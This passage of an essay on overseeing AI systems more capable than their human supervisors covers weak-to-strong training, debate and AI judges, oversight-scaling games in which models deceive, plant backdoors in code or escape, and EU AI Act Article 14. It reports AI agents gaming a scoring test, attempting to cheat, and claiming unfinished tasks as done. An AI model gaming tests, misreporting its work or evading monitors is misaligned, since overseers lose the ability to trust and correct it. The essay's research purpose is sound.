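If the nurses are right 60% of the time, the model trained on their marks is right 75% of the time, and the same model trained on correct marks is right 90% of the time, the PGR is (75 − 60) / (90 − 60) = 0.5. A PGR of 0 means that the large model does no better than its supervisor, and 1 means that weak labels worked as well as correct ones. PGR does not measure whether the result is good enough, since the triage system in this example still gets one patient in four wrong. Calculating it also requires correct answers, which nobody would have for a task that people can't check.

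The 2023 results varied a lot by task. On 22 sets of language questions, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the performance gap when its labels came from a model about as capable as GPT-2, which was released in 2019. This rose to nearly 80% when the researchers changed the training to favour confident answers even where they contradicted the labels. On chess puzzles, the share recovered was close to zero with the weakest supervisors but could exceed 40% when the gap between the two models was small. When the models had to predict which ChatGPT answers people preferred, they usually recovered only about 10%. That task is part of RLHF, so Burns and colleagues concluded that RLHF would probably work poorly for superhuman models without further research.

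Long training on weak labels also made the large models copy more of the small model's mistakes. The larger the model being trained, the fewer it copied, which is encouraging, but human mistakes may be easier to copy. A model trained on huge amounts of human writing could become very good at predicting what a nurse would say, including when she is wrong. GPT-4 had not been trained in a similar way to imitate a small model. Its training data had also probably contained human answers to many of the test questions, so its ability to answer them may have been unusually easy to bring out. Burns and colleagues acknowledged both problems, which make their results look better than they would be for a superhuman system.

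### What later work changed

*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) analysed the idea mathematically. In classification tasks such as triage, the main limits come from the weak supervisor and from what the training optimises. The supervisor must be reasonably accurate, its confidence must match how often it is right, and the strong model must not train on its labels for too long. A provider that trains a triage model on nurses' labels therefore still has good reason to find nurses with better judgment.

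*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 pairs of models and found that the strong model gained more from the weak supervisor on tasks where the two differed more. Some of the gain may therefore come from things the weak model gets right and the strong one doesn't. If so, the earlier estimates of the ceiling were too low.

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its AI system Claude had found a much larger improvement. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes how two researchers spent seven days adjusting four existing methods for predicting people's preferences between chatbot answers. Their best PGR was 0.23. Nine Claude agents then worked on the same problem for five days, at a cost of about $18,000, and reached 0.97.

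This nearly closes the gap on the kind of task that had gone worst in 2023, but the two models tested were very small, with about 0.5 and 4 billion parameters. The best method also worked on mathematics and programming questions, while another worked on mathematics but failed on programming. When the researchers tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's training systems, the gain was half a percentage point, which could have been chance.

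The agents could also submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, so they could tune their methods to the test. Some changed their answer to a single question and worked out the correct answer from whether the score rose. On the mathematics questions, they noticed that the most common answer was often right, so they didn't need the weak model's labels. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks. The agents could cheat even though a score based on correct answers guided the whole search.

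### Weak models as judges

A provider could also have a weaker model judge a stronger one's work. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested this at Google DeepMind in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, using nine sets of two-choice questions on subjects including logic, mathematics and science. Copies of Gemini Pro 1.5 debated the answers, and most of the judges were less capable models.

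On every kind of question, judges were more accurate after a debate than after hearing from a single consultant assigned to a random side. Compared with letting the judge answer alone, debate helped when only the debaters could read the source text, but it brought a small advantage or none when everyone had the same information and the judge was less able. Superhuman systems would create more of these gaps in ability.

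In another version, the strong model chose which answer to defend, as a real system would. A judge who heard only from that model was equally convinced whether it had chosen the right answer or the wrong one. Training the model on such verdicts would reinforce its existing errors. When an opponent argued against the model, the judge accepted correct choices slightly less often but was much better at rejecting wrong ones.

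Kenton and colleagues did not train any models on the judges' verdicts. They suspect that the judges did badly partly because they had been trained to answer questions rather than assess debates. Judges trained to assess debates might therefore do better.

### When the checker makes the same mistakes

An AI judge is only useful if it catches the other system's errors. Suppose a hospital checks its triage system with a second model, and each is right 90% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, both will be wrong about only 1% of patients. The second model will disagree with the first on about nine in ten of the first one's errors, and a nurse can review those patients.

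They would agree on 82% of patients by chance, because both would be right about 81% and both wrong about 1%. If the hospital finds they agree on 94%, both must be wrong about 7% of patients, and the checker exposes only three of every ten errors. A manager might easily take the high rate of agreement as good news.

Researchers can correct for this chance agreement with the following formula:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

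In the example, this gives (0.94 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.67. A value of 0 would mean independent mistakes. Goel and colleagues built a more detailed version that also accounts for how confident each model is and whether two models choose the same wrong answer.

They then had nine models judge the answers of 39 others without seeing the correct answers. Every judge gave higher marks to models that resembled it, even after controlling for the accuracy of the models being judged. For example, one of Alibaba's Qwen models judged a smaller Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a Llama model from Meta 67% of the time, though the Llama model scored higher on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51%, against 41% for the smaller Qwen model).

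Choosing a judge from another company may not solve the problem, because the bias extended to similar models from different families. Goel and colleagues also found that models made more similar mistakes as they became more capable. The models they tested date from 2024 or earlier, so the exact figures have limited relevance now, but a hospital could easily run the same test on old triage cases before buying a checker.

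### Oversight as a contest

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, treat oversight as a game between an overseer and a system trying to get past it. They give each model separate ratings for the two roles, using the Elo system from chess. The overseer's chance of winning is:

1 / (1 + 10^(*D*/400))

Here *D* is the system's rating in the game minus the overseer's. An overseer with the same rating as the system wins half the time, one rated 400 points lower wins about 9% of the time, and one rated 800 points lower wins about 1% of the time.

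Engels and colleagues distinguished a model's skill at a particular game from its general ability, which they estimated from Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of language models. They expected a model to need some minimum ability to play at all. Above that level, they expected its skill to rise with its ability until extra ability no longer helped, as in noughts and crosses, where two perfect players always draw. Models' skill at a simple counting game roughly followed this pattern.

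The overseer's chance of success therefore depends on the game as well as on the gap in general ability. In a good game for oversight, the overseer would have an advantage when both sides are equally able, and further improvements in oversight would help the overseer more than improvements in evasion would help its opponent.

### One large step or several small ones

An overseer that cannot supervise a very capable system might supervise one slightly more capable than itself, which could then supervise the next. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight. Burns and colleagues found that adding two models of intermediate size between the weak supervisor and the final model improved results in their chess experiment but made no difference in predicting people's preferences.

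An invented example shows when the extra steps help. Suppose the overseer has a 600-point advantage in the game when both sides are equally able, and each point of general ability adds one point of skill. The system has 1,000 points more general ability than the overseer. Supervising it in one step, the overseer is 400 points behind and succeeds 9% of the time.

With five steps of 200 points each, every overseer is 400 points ahead and succeeds about 91% of the time. All five must succeed, which happens 62% of the time if the steps are independent. Ten steps would be slightly worse, at 58%, because there are more chances to fail.

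Splitting oversight into smaller steps makes it less likely to succeed if the system has the advantage over an overseer of equal ability. Suppose that advantage is 200 Elo points and the system's general ability is 400 points above the overseer's. Oversight in a single step succeeds 3% of the time. If two steps each cover half the gap, each succeeds 9% of the time, so both succeed less than 1% of the time.

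Engels and colleagues measured overseers and systems in four games. They then estimated how often oversight would succeed when the system was 400 points above the overseer in general ability, using the best number of steps for each game.

| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success | As models become more capable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the one hidden enemy among six players | 13.5% | Detection improves faster than deception |
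| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% | Judging improves, but persuading the judge does not |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden flaw added to a program | 10.0% | Adding flaws improves faster than spotting them |
| Wargames | Stop an AI system from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% | Monitoring improves, but escaping hardly changes |

The success rate for debate looks much better than the others, but a judge who picked a side at random would succeed 50% of the time. Success rates fell further in all the games as the gap between overseer and system widened, although the rate for debate could not fall much.

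These percentages are rough guides to how the games work and don't predict how often real oversight would fail. The researchers told the models to behave deceptively, which may differ from deception that a model learns in training. Many of the flaws hidden in the programs would have been obvious to a person. The calculation also treats a system that has lost one game as a trustworthy overseer in the next, though it may only have failed to deceive that one opponent. If the steps share a weakness, the whole chain's chance of success may be quite different from the product of the separate chances.

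Even a small failure rate adds up over time. If a company repeats the process every month and it fails 1% of the time, the chance of at least one failure passes 50% after 69 months. Regulators set numerical targets for aircraft and nuclear reactors, and Engels and colleagues want similar estimates for AI oversight.

### Making an agent more cautious when it causes harm

Weak overseers can also limit a stronger agent while it is in use. Overman and Bayati propose a method in which each overseer scores the agent's possible actions without having to know what the agent should do. The scores only need to change noticeably when an action is risky.

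Suppose an agent runs the emergency department's queue and considers sending a patient home. The safe alternative, or baseline, is to leave the patient for the nurse. The method works as follows:

1. The agent scores each action by how useful it expects the action to be, say 10 for sending the patient home and 4 for the baseline.
2. Several overseers, which could be smaller models or simple rules, also score both actions. The method adds up the differences between their two scores, which come to 3 in this case.
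3. It multiplies this total by a caution level and subtracts the result from the agent's score for sending the patient home.
4. The agent takes the action with the highest remaining score.
5. After each action, someone or something records whether it caused harm, and the caution level goes up or down.

At a caution level of 1, sending the patient home scores 10 − 3 = 7, the highest of the options, so the agent does that. At a level of 3, it scores 10 − 9 = 1, so the agent leaves the patient for the nurse.

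The hospital sets a target, such as harm in no more than 2% of decisions, and the caution level adjusts to meet it. The level might rise by 0.49 after a harmful action and fall by 0.01 after a harmless one. One harmful action then raises the level as much as 49 harmless ones lower it, which keeps the long-run rate of harm at or below 2%. Overman and Bayati prove that this limit holds even if an adversary chooses the situations the agent faces, provided that enough caution eventually prevents harm.

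In the experiments, weaker overseers restrained a stronger agent that was trying to do harm while fixing software. The method also reduced unethical choices in text-based games, and the rate of violations stayed close to the target in both settings.

The method's main weakness in triage is that someone must notice the harm. If a patient dies at home and the hospital never finds out, the method records a success and lowers the caution level. The guarantee also covers only an average, so it allows a few disasters among many harmless decisions. The penalty counts any difference from the baseline, so the agent becomes less likely to take an action when an overseer considers it much safer than the baseline. The method seems best suited to frequent decisions whose harms are small and visible.

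### AI systems that do alignment research

If overseers are not good enough, people could ask AI systems to develop better alignment methods. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner used Claude Opus 4.8 agents to work on ten problems, including deception, flattery and leaking private information. The agents searched the literature, proposed training methods and tested them on small models. Each method was scored by what share of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result it closed.

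According to Anthropic's summary, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap on each of the ten problems. The best methods also reduced the unwanted behaviour on a test the agents had never seen, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average, compared with 20% for methods that experienced researchers proposed. However, the researchers had at most eight hours and could not revise their ideas after seeing the results, while the agents' figure was the best of about 150 attempts.

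In a test closer to weak oversight, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to improve an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8, before most of its alignment training. Within 60 hours, Sonnet found a method that closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. A weaker model can evidently find useful training methods for a stronger one when it has tests to measure progress. But Anthropic used its own training for the released model and did not report replacing it with Sonnet's method.

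People had to decide what counted as success, but they did not have to judge every attempt. They chose the problems, selected and validated the tests, kept some hidden, and ruled out methods that made the models less capable. They also banned shortcuts such as training on test questions. Before each experiment, the agent had to write a short paper explaining its method, so that a person could later understand and perhaps verify it.

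Other copies of Opus 4.8 checked that the code followed the rules and matched the paper. A separate check by Opus 4.8 found attempts to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 transcripts. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of them, because the model still tends to reveal such attempts in its written reasoning. But the checker and the researcher were the same model, so they may well have had the same blind spots.

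Anthropic also lists what the tests could not show. Some problems are too rare or too new for any test to exist. The methods may have damaged abilities that nobody measured, and the researchers did not check whether the improvements would last through extensive further training on other tasks.

In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute think the greatest danger lies in judgements that are hard to check. Suppose agents produce hundreds of studies suggesting that the next model is safe. Someone must then judge whether the tests reflect how the model would behave in real use, and how strong the combined evidence is. Errors in both judgements are hard to spot, and agents trained to satisfy human reviewers will tend to make the ones that reviewers miss.

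Combining the studies can produce a wrong conclusion even if each one reports its uncertainty correctly. If ten studies each have an independent 10% chance of being misleading, all ten will almost never mislead together. But if they all depend on one assumption that has a 5% chance of being false, there is at least a 5% chance that all ten are worthless. Such dependence is likely because the agents doing the studies share training data and methods. In most sciences, later work exposes the mistake, but people might discover it only after releasing a dangerous model.

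Chen and colleagues accept much of this argument and say it is partly why they chose problems with objective tests. Their results show that agents can improve a model's score on a known problem. Bowkis and colleagues worry that people may not be able to tell whether the known problems are the ones that matter.

### Do AI companies use these methods?

In October 2026, Bodkin and colleagues wrote that there is "no documented case" of a frontier AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production. Their study was mainly about whether people understand AI-written research, and the claim is one sentence in their literature review, so it is weaker evidence than a systematic search would provide. Companies also keep many of their training methods secret.

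The best candidates for counter-examples involve AI systems that check other AI systems. Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, describes a workflow at the company where automatic reviews check the agents' work and people step in only for exceptions. An OpenAI researcher who posts as roon wrote that staff have "no choice but to ask another astra to read/use the outputs" of the company's Astra model. Bodkin and colleagues report both statements and add that developers now apply control techniques to deployed agents. These techniques should work even against a model that tries to subvert them.

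Whether these examples disprove the claim depends on what counts as scalable oversight. If using AI to review AI is enough, the claim is wrong, because AI companies clearly do this. But in debate and recursive reward modelling, the AI's help is supposed to let a person soundly judge work they could not otherwise assess. Neither Cherny's description nor roon's remark shows that this happens, and roon's suggests that people sometimes rely on the second model because they have stopped reading the work themselves. Under this narrower definition, the examples that Bodkin and colleagues report don't disprove the claim. The Sonnet 5 experiment doesn't either, because it was a research trial on an early version of a commercial model.

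Companies could publish better evidence. Bodkin and colleagues describe a proposal by Chan and colleagues in which a company tells an AI system to sabotage the company's research, then measures whether the sabotage is detected by everyday oversight. Like the fictional threats in baggage screening, this test would give a hit rate only for the kinds of sabotage the company had thought to try.

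## Could Article 14 be met for a system that no person can check?

AI help may eventually let people check systems that outperform them, but no experiment has yet shown that it does so reliably. A provider might want to sell a high-risk system that works very well but that nobody can properly check. A strict reading of Article 14 would forbid the sale, while a flexible reading requires only proportionate oversight and lets the overseer rely on AI tools. No court appears to have chosen between these readings, and the duties don't begin until December 2027 at the earliest.

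### The case for the strict reading

The strict reading starts from Article 14(1), which requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system "effectively" while it is in use. The requirement has no exception for systems too capable for people to check, and the words "when technically feasible" in Article 14(3) do not qualify it. A nurse who can work every control on the triage system but cannot tell when to use them is arguably not overseeing it effectively.

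A provider also can't easily defend weak oversight by pointing to excellent accuracy, because the Act requires accuracy separately, in Article 15.

Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that high-risk agents cannot currently be placed on the EU market if their behaviour drifts after release in ways the provider cannot trace. Such drift can happen, for instance, because an agent builds up memories or finds new uses for its tools. The provider has to assess an agent against the Act's requirements before selling it. If the agent's behaviour can later move outside what the provider assessed without anyone noticing, the provider can't show that the agent still meets the requirements on oversight, accuracy and logging.

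They wrote in April 2026, before the Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties, so their conclusion applies only once those duties begin. Drift is also a different problem from a competence gap, since a triage system could outperform every doctor without changing after its release. But the argument does show that when a provider cannot demonstrate that a product meets an essential requirement, the requirement still applies and the product stays off the market.

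### The case for the flexible reading

The flexible reading relies on "commensurate" in Article 14(3) and "as appropriate and proportionate" in Article 14(4). None of the five abilities listed in Article 14(4) is judging whether a particular output is right. The European Commission's summary of the article also describes oversight as proportional, although the Commission warns that its summaries are not legally binding.

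Nannini and colleagues support part of this reading. They think that, outside biometric identification, the Act does not always require a person to intervene before a decision takes effect. The provider's risk assessment determines whether people should approve an action beforehand, watch it as it happens or review it later.

Article 14 also lets the human overseer use tools. A nurse who uses a critic model to find doubtful marks, and then examines those patients, is still overseeing the system. If she only passes on the critic's verdicts, the critic is effectively the overseer.

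The article's purpose may be the strongest support for the flexible reading. Suppose the triage system is right about 99% of patients and the best doctor about 95%. Among 10,000 patients, the system makes 100 errors and the doctor 500. Banning the system would then cause 400 extra errors, an odd result for an article that aims to minimise risks to health. A strict reader could reply that Article 14(2) also protects fundamental rights, and that the tests behind the 99% figure may have missed something.

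Both sides can cite the opening words of Article 14(4), under which the five abilities serve "the purpose of implementing paragraphs 1, 2 and 3". A flexible reader thinks the list spells out what effective oversight is. A strict reader replies that a list meant to implement paragraph 1 can't lower the standard set there. The word "commensurate" doesn't clearly favour either side, since it allows light oversight of a harmless system but requires more for a dangerous one.

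The answer depends largely on what counts as checking. The hospital can notice a drop in the system's accuracy even if nobody there is better at triage than the system. Suppose it follows up 300 randomly chosen patients each month and compares the system's marks with their eventual diagnoses. If the system is still 99% accurate, the hospital should find about three errors. If accuracy has fallen to 95%, it should find about 15.

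The flexible reading therefore seems more persuasive for triage, where people can oversee the system's overall results even if they can't judge each mark. The strict reading seems more persuasive where people can check neither the individual outputs nor the overall results, because it is hard to say in what sense anyone oversees such a system.

### A triage system that outperforms every doctor

The table applies Article 14(4) to the 99% accurate system, with a nurse as the overseer. The third column lists what critique, debate or task decomposition might achieve if they worked well.

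| Ability in Article 14(4) | What the competence gap removes | What scalable oversight could restore | What remains undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Understand the system's limits and monitor it | She can notice a sudden change, but may miss an error the system has always made | A second model could search past cases for groups of patients whom the system often gets wrong | Finding errors that both models make, or that never show up in the records |
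| (b) Remain aware of automation bias | She still knows about the bias, but can't tell harmful deference from sensible deference | Arguments for both marks could make her less likely to accept the first one she reads | Preventing her from relying too much on the models that help her |
| (c) Interpret the output correctly | She knows what "not urgent" means, but may not follow the reasons for it | Splitting the reasons into findings she can check, such as a pulse or a blood pressure | Making sure that these findings really determined the mark |
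| (d) Disregard, override or reverse the output | She can still change a mark, but rarely has good grounds to | A critic could give her a specific objection to investigate | Showing that her overrides then do more good than harm |
| (e) Intervene or stop the system | She can still press the button, but individual marks won't tell her when to | A monitoring model could warn her of unusual behaviour | Sorting the waiting patients by hand, with more errors than the system would make |

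Point (d) causes the most trouble in practice. The nurse must be able to override the system "in any particular situation", but with a system this accurate, her overrides reduce accuracy unless more than half of them are right. The provider might therefore let her move patients up the queue but not down, and call this proportionate. A strict reader would object that "any particular situation" includes situations where she wants to move someone down. The provider could probably satisfy both readings by requiring a second opinion before a move down instead of forbidding it.

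Whether the hospital has anyone competent to assign depends on what the overseer must do. If the overseer must know which patients the provider left out of its tests, follow up the monthly sample and recognise when to stop the system, an experienced nurse could qualify with some help from a statistician, even though the system is better than she is at triage.

### Setting the rules before the system acts

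People who cannot judge a system's individual decisions may still be able to exercise anticipatory oversight. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) develop this idea for AI agents in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*. They argue that an agent loses the autonomy that made it useful if a person approves each action, but if a person only reviews overall patterns, the harm may already have happened.

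Their main example is an agent that manages email for a woman who leads a research group. It declines each meeting for a good reason, such as a full calendar or an unfamiliar sender. But students often ask for meetings at short notice, so over a week the refusals fall disproportionately on students who need supervision, which she would never have agreed to.

Baum and colleagues want the person in charge to write a "normative agenda" before the agent starts work. An emergency department that let an agent run its whole queue could write one with four kinds of content:

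- **Purposes.** The sickest patients see a doctor first. If two patients are equally sick, the one who has waited longer goes first.
- **Limits of authority.** The agent may reorder the queue but may not send anyone home.
- **Considerations for unclear cases.** Patients should not wait longer because they find it hard to describe their symptoms.
- **Escalation triggers.** The agent must call a nurse if a vital sign is missing or if it is unsure about a patient.

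The agent then works within this agenda, and staff later review what it did, looking for patterns across many patients as well as single mistakes. They might discover that patients with dementia waited 40 minutes longer than others who were equally ill, because patients with clearer complaints kept overtaking them. The hospital could then add a trigger that calls a nurse whenever two people have overtaken the same patient. Staff still oversee the agent directly, but the agenda determines when that oversight begins.

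People delegate work to each other in much the same way, but usually write less down. A manager can rely on a colleague's training and ask whether he understands why something matters. Baum and colleagues think neither is dependable with an AI agent, so people have to make their expectations explicit.

Written expectations alone are not enough, since the agent may not follow them. Nannini and colleagues point out that language models learn from texts with many examples of people and AI systems evading oversight, and that further training may accidentally reward evasion. They therefore want limits outside the model. For example, an agent that only summarises emails should be technically unable to send or delete them.

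They also describe a rule of thumb that Spain's data protection authority adopted in February 2026. Under this rule, an agent should have human oversight if it combines untrusted input, access to sensitive data and autonomous actions that affect people. A triage agent that reads patients' messages, opens their medical records and reorders the queue does all three, so it would need human oversight.

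### The limits of anticipatory oversight

Baum and colleagues argue that their approach is compatible with Article 14 and connect it to four of the five abilities in Article 14(4), leaving out awareness of automation bias. This is a notable gap, because someone who regularly reads a hundred tidy records may come to trust them too readily.

They also acknowledge that an agenda and a schedule of reviews can create an illusion of control. A hospital could hold the weekly meeting and file the minutes without changing anything. They add that reviewing takes time and attention, which the employer has to provide, and that the records must be short enough to read, because written justifications would not help if there were too many for people to get through.

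Their account also covers only one person in charge of one or more agents. They say it would need further work to apply to several people who share oversight, agents that negotiate with each other, or an institution in charge of an agent. The triage example already goes beyond the case they claim to cover, because an emergency department is part of an institution and has many staff who share oversight.

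Baum and colleagues also do not think the technology needed for anticipatory oversight exists yet. They cite a live test of deployed agents by Shapira and colleagues that found eleven kinds of failure. In some cases, agents reported completing tasks that they had not completed. If high-risk agents need anticipatory oversight and current technology cannot support it, Baum and colleagues think organisations should wait before using such agents. They leave open whether using them anyway would breach Article 14, because Article 14(3) requires case-by-case judgement.

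Anticipatory oversight helps most when a system acts too fast or too often for people to follow. It helps only partly when the system is more competent than its overseers. A medical director can forbid a triage agent to send people home even if the agent is better at triage than she is. But she can improve its agenda only if she can recognise bad results. Later diagnoses let her do this for many triage decisions, but other tasks may offer no such check.

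### What if people can't follow or undo what an agent does?

In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) doubt that Article 14 suits agents. They argue that it is naive to assume, as Article 14(4) does, that people can make sense of a system's behaviour in real time and that it is technically feasible to halt or reverse its actions. An automatic shutdown works only if someone has specified in advance what should trigger it, and an agent in a new situation may fail in a way that nobody foresaw. Undoing its actions requires a safe earlier state to return to, which may not exist.

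One example is a series of experiments in which Anthropic's Claude ran a vending machine. In the first, it repeatedly sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked for them. A later version in the offices of the *Wall Street Journal* lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console. Much of the loss built up over many small decisions, and using a stop button after the giveaway would not have recovered the console.

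Escalation triggers, like automatic shutdowns, cover only the problems that someone thought of in advance. Baum and colleagues would revise the agenda after every review, but this would protect only patients treated after the first one was harmed.

Nannini and colleagues think that if an action can't be undone and its remaining risk is unacceptable, reviewing it later is not enough, and a person must be able to step in beforehand. To avoid a bottleneck, the agent could pause only the steps that depend on the disputed action. For example, it could wait for a nurse's approval before cancelling a patient's scan, and keep sorting the other patients in the meantime.

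A strict reader could accept everything that Gardhouse and colleagues say about agents and still defend Article 14. On this view, the article requires that people be able to follow and stop an agent before it can be sold. The requirement does not depend on this being possible for every agent, and an agent that fails it should stay off the market.

Gardhouse and colleagues' criticism of how the Act divides responsibility is harder to answer. The provider must design oversight measures or describe them to the hospital, but they argue that the hospital has no clear duty to carry out complex ones. Baum and colleagues suggest that the hospital's duties in Article 26 could include writing and maintaining an agenda. If Gardhouse and colleagues are right, a hospital could buy a system with an excellent oversight plan and carry out very little of the plan.

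### Testing the overseers

Design documents can't establish whether human oversight reduces harm, so a hospital or a regulator would have to test it. Bodkin and colleagues describe a proposal by Lin and colleagues, who believe that oversight becomes meaningless when overseers' understanding falls below a threshold. Lin and colleagues want organisations to check periodically, without AI help, whether their overseers are still above it. There are precedents outside AI, such as the licensing examinations that nuclear power plant operators have to pass.

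For triage, a test could use old cases with known outcomes, as described earlier. But the test becomes very demanding when the system is 99% accurate. A nurse who overturns 60% of its wrong marks must overturn fewer than about 0.6% of its right marks, or her overrides will add more errors than they remove. To show with 95% confidence that she meets this standard, she would have to review about 500 right marks without overturning any.

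Her hit rate is also hard to measure. If she catches 30 of 50 wrong marks, her true rate could plausibly be from 46% to 72%. The system makes one error in every 100 cases, so it would take about 5,000 ordinary cases to find 50 wrong marks. To avoid that wait, the hospital would have to add errors, and seeing more of them may make her more alert than she is on a normal shift.

Testing the whole arrangement might be more practical. The hospital could run the same cases through the system alone, the system with a group of nurses, and the system with nurses and a critic model. The provider could use the results to choose the best arrangement under the flexible reading, but under the strict reading the results could rule out a sale. If both versions with nurses did worse than the system alone, that would be good evidence that these nurses could not oversee individual marks effectively.

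Someone would also have to set a pass mark. Gardhouse and colleagues note that providers mostly assess their own compliance, and that the technical standard on accuracy offers metrics but no minimum threshold. If the final standard on oversight also leaves out a threshold, a provider could choose the pass mark and decide whether its own system meets it.

### Proving that people understand automated research

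Bodkin and colleagues propose a test of understanding for AI companies, where models now do much of the research. Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its research and development work in August 2026, meaning that the model completes most of a task from a general request while a person supervises, corrects and approves the result. Bodkin and colleagues point out that this person does not have to understand the result.

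Their proposal, which they call comprehension audits, works as follows:

1. Independent auditors with long-term access to the company choose a piece of research, such as a change to how the company trains its models, and study it.
2. They call a meeting with the people responsible, at short notice so that nobody has time to cram.
3. The researchers explain what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. They may use AI to find and display material, but not to produce their answers.
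4. The auditors award a pass, a conditional pass or a fail.
5. After a fail, the company pauses further development of the work and any release that depends on it, including for internal use, until the researchers can show that they understand it.

After repeated failures, the team would temporarily lose permission to release anything. The auditors would not expect any one person to understand everything, but each important aspect would need at least one researcher who could explain it. The rules would also protect individuals from punishment, so they would have less reason to hide what they don't know.

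Sampling would keep the number of audits manageable. If a company does not properly understand a quarter of its research, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If the share is 5%, the same chance requires 90 audits. However, finding one failure would not show how widespread the problem is, because 17 audits would find at least one 58% of the time even if the share were only 5%.

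The researchers would need to understand the design, the code and the research process well, but would not have to explain why a model behaves as it does. This exemption is reasonable, because nobody in the field can fully explain a model's behavior. However, it also means a team could pass by explaining exactly how it trained a model, without knowing whether the model will deceive its users.

Nobody has tried comprehension audits yet, and Bodkin and colleagues describe the grading criteria as immature. There are few qualified auditors, and they mostly depend on companies' voluntary cooperation. OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to admit independent evaluators, but neither commitment includes testing what staff understand.

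The audits would apply something like the strict reading of Article 14 to AI research, by requiring work to stop if nobody can explain it. A company would lose the most from this rule when its models began to produce useful work that no expert could follow. Bodkin and colleagues expect competitive pressure to weaken voluntary audits, and consider an external mandate the strongest protection against this.

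### What Article 14 does not reach

Article 14 as it stands could not provide that mandate, because it applies only to high-risk systems. Gardhouse and colleagues note that many AI agents are not classed as high-risk.

The Act also distinguishes a general-purpose model, which can perform a wide range of tasks, from the systems that companies build on it. If a company builds a triage agent on another company's model, the agent must comply with Article 14, while the model comes under a separate chapter of the Act. The triage company has to help nurses understand the agent's capacities and limitations, but Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that model developers have to disclose enough for it to do so.

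An AI company's internal research agent can fall outside Article 14, because writing code and running experiments on new models are not in themselves high-risk uses under the Act. The same model might therefore need a trained human overseer when it triages patients with minor injuries, but not when it helps to design its successor.

Bodkin and colleagues consider this kind of internal use a serious gap in any rule that takes effect only when a company publicly releases a model. They note that recent high-profile incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic involved unreleased models.

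### Loss of control in the Code of Practice

The Act has additional rules for general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning risk that comes from the capabilities of the most advanced models. According to Nannini and colleagues, a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations or if the European Commission designates it. Developers must identify and mitigate these risks.

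A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers can comply. Gardhouse and colleagues count 24 signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, while Meta has refused to sign.

The Code lists loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct or stop a model, among the systemic risks that developers must address. Gardhouse and colleagues report that its possible sources of risk include a lack of oversight and a model's ability to evade human oversight. But they find little guidance in the Code on what developers should do. It briefly mentions making a model's reasoning transparent but discusses no other specific ways of controlling agents, such as oversight protocols or emergency stops. Developers choose the measures they consider appropriate and justify their choice.

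The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that the Code requires developers to assign people four responsibilities: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. These people must receive enough staff, money, computing power and information.

"Risk oversight" here most likely means supervising how the company manages its risks, which a board committee could do without looking at a model's outputs. The Code therefore does not appear to require a human overseer in the sense of Article 14, who can interpret a system's outputs, override them and stop the system. A developer could still decide that its model needs such a person, or it could choose automated monitoring if it could justify that choice.

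## Does oversight have a purpose when the human is less able?

Most arguments for human oversight assume that the overseer will catch some of the system's mistakes. If nobody available can judge its work well enough to do that, there may be other reasons to keep people involved. People should arguably decide what the system is for, someone must answer for what it does, and a hospital may owe its patients a human decision.

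*Better together?* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025) finds similar reasons in the literature on oversight and fairness. An overseer can correct errors and bias, be held legally liable, and bring empathy to a decision. Only the first clearly requires the overseer to spot the system's mistakes. The paper considers human involvement "a normative and political choice", which people might still make even if machines could do all the overseeing. But Article 14 of the AI Act only partly supports this view, because its stated aims do not include human autonomy, which scholars and the 2019 Guidelines often cite.

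### Deciding what triage is for

A system that could perfectly predict how each patient's condition will develop would still not determine who should be treated first. For example, a man with a broken wrist has waited six hours, and a woman in slightly more danger has just arrived. Someone has to decide how much his wait should count against her greater danger.

Baum and colleagues use an example from the philosopher Giulio Mecacci to make a similar point. A self-driving car may brake, merge and give way flawlessly, yet ignore its owner's plan to get home safely rather than quickly. It could drive much better than its owner and still drive in a way the owner would reject. They add that careful people in the same job may set different priorities, so others should be able to challenge the decisions of the person in charge.

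*Beyond Procedural Compliance* (Xie and Cullen, 2025) similarly treats the ability to judge where using AI is morally suitable as part of oversight. Xie and Cullen want schools and employers to teach this ability, but their paper is theoretical and has no evidence on how well people can exercise it when overseeing a far more capable system.

The competence gap weakens this argument less than it weakens the argument from accuracy, but it is still a problem because people choose priorities partly by predicting their consequences. A medical director might tell the triage system that nobody may wait more than four hours. The system could meet that limit by moving minor cases forward just before their time runs out, which would delay sicker patients. If the system can foresee this and she can't, she needs its forecast to choose well. She still has the authority to set the goal, but a misleading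 forecast could steer her choice.

### Someone to answer for the decision

An AI system has no legal personality, so a court can't order it to compensate a patient. Corrêa and colleagues argue that human oversight helps the law identify who is liable. But the hospital or the provider could pay compensation even if nobody monitored the system, so liability alone is a rather weak reason to have a nurse monitor it.

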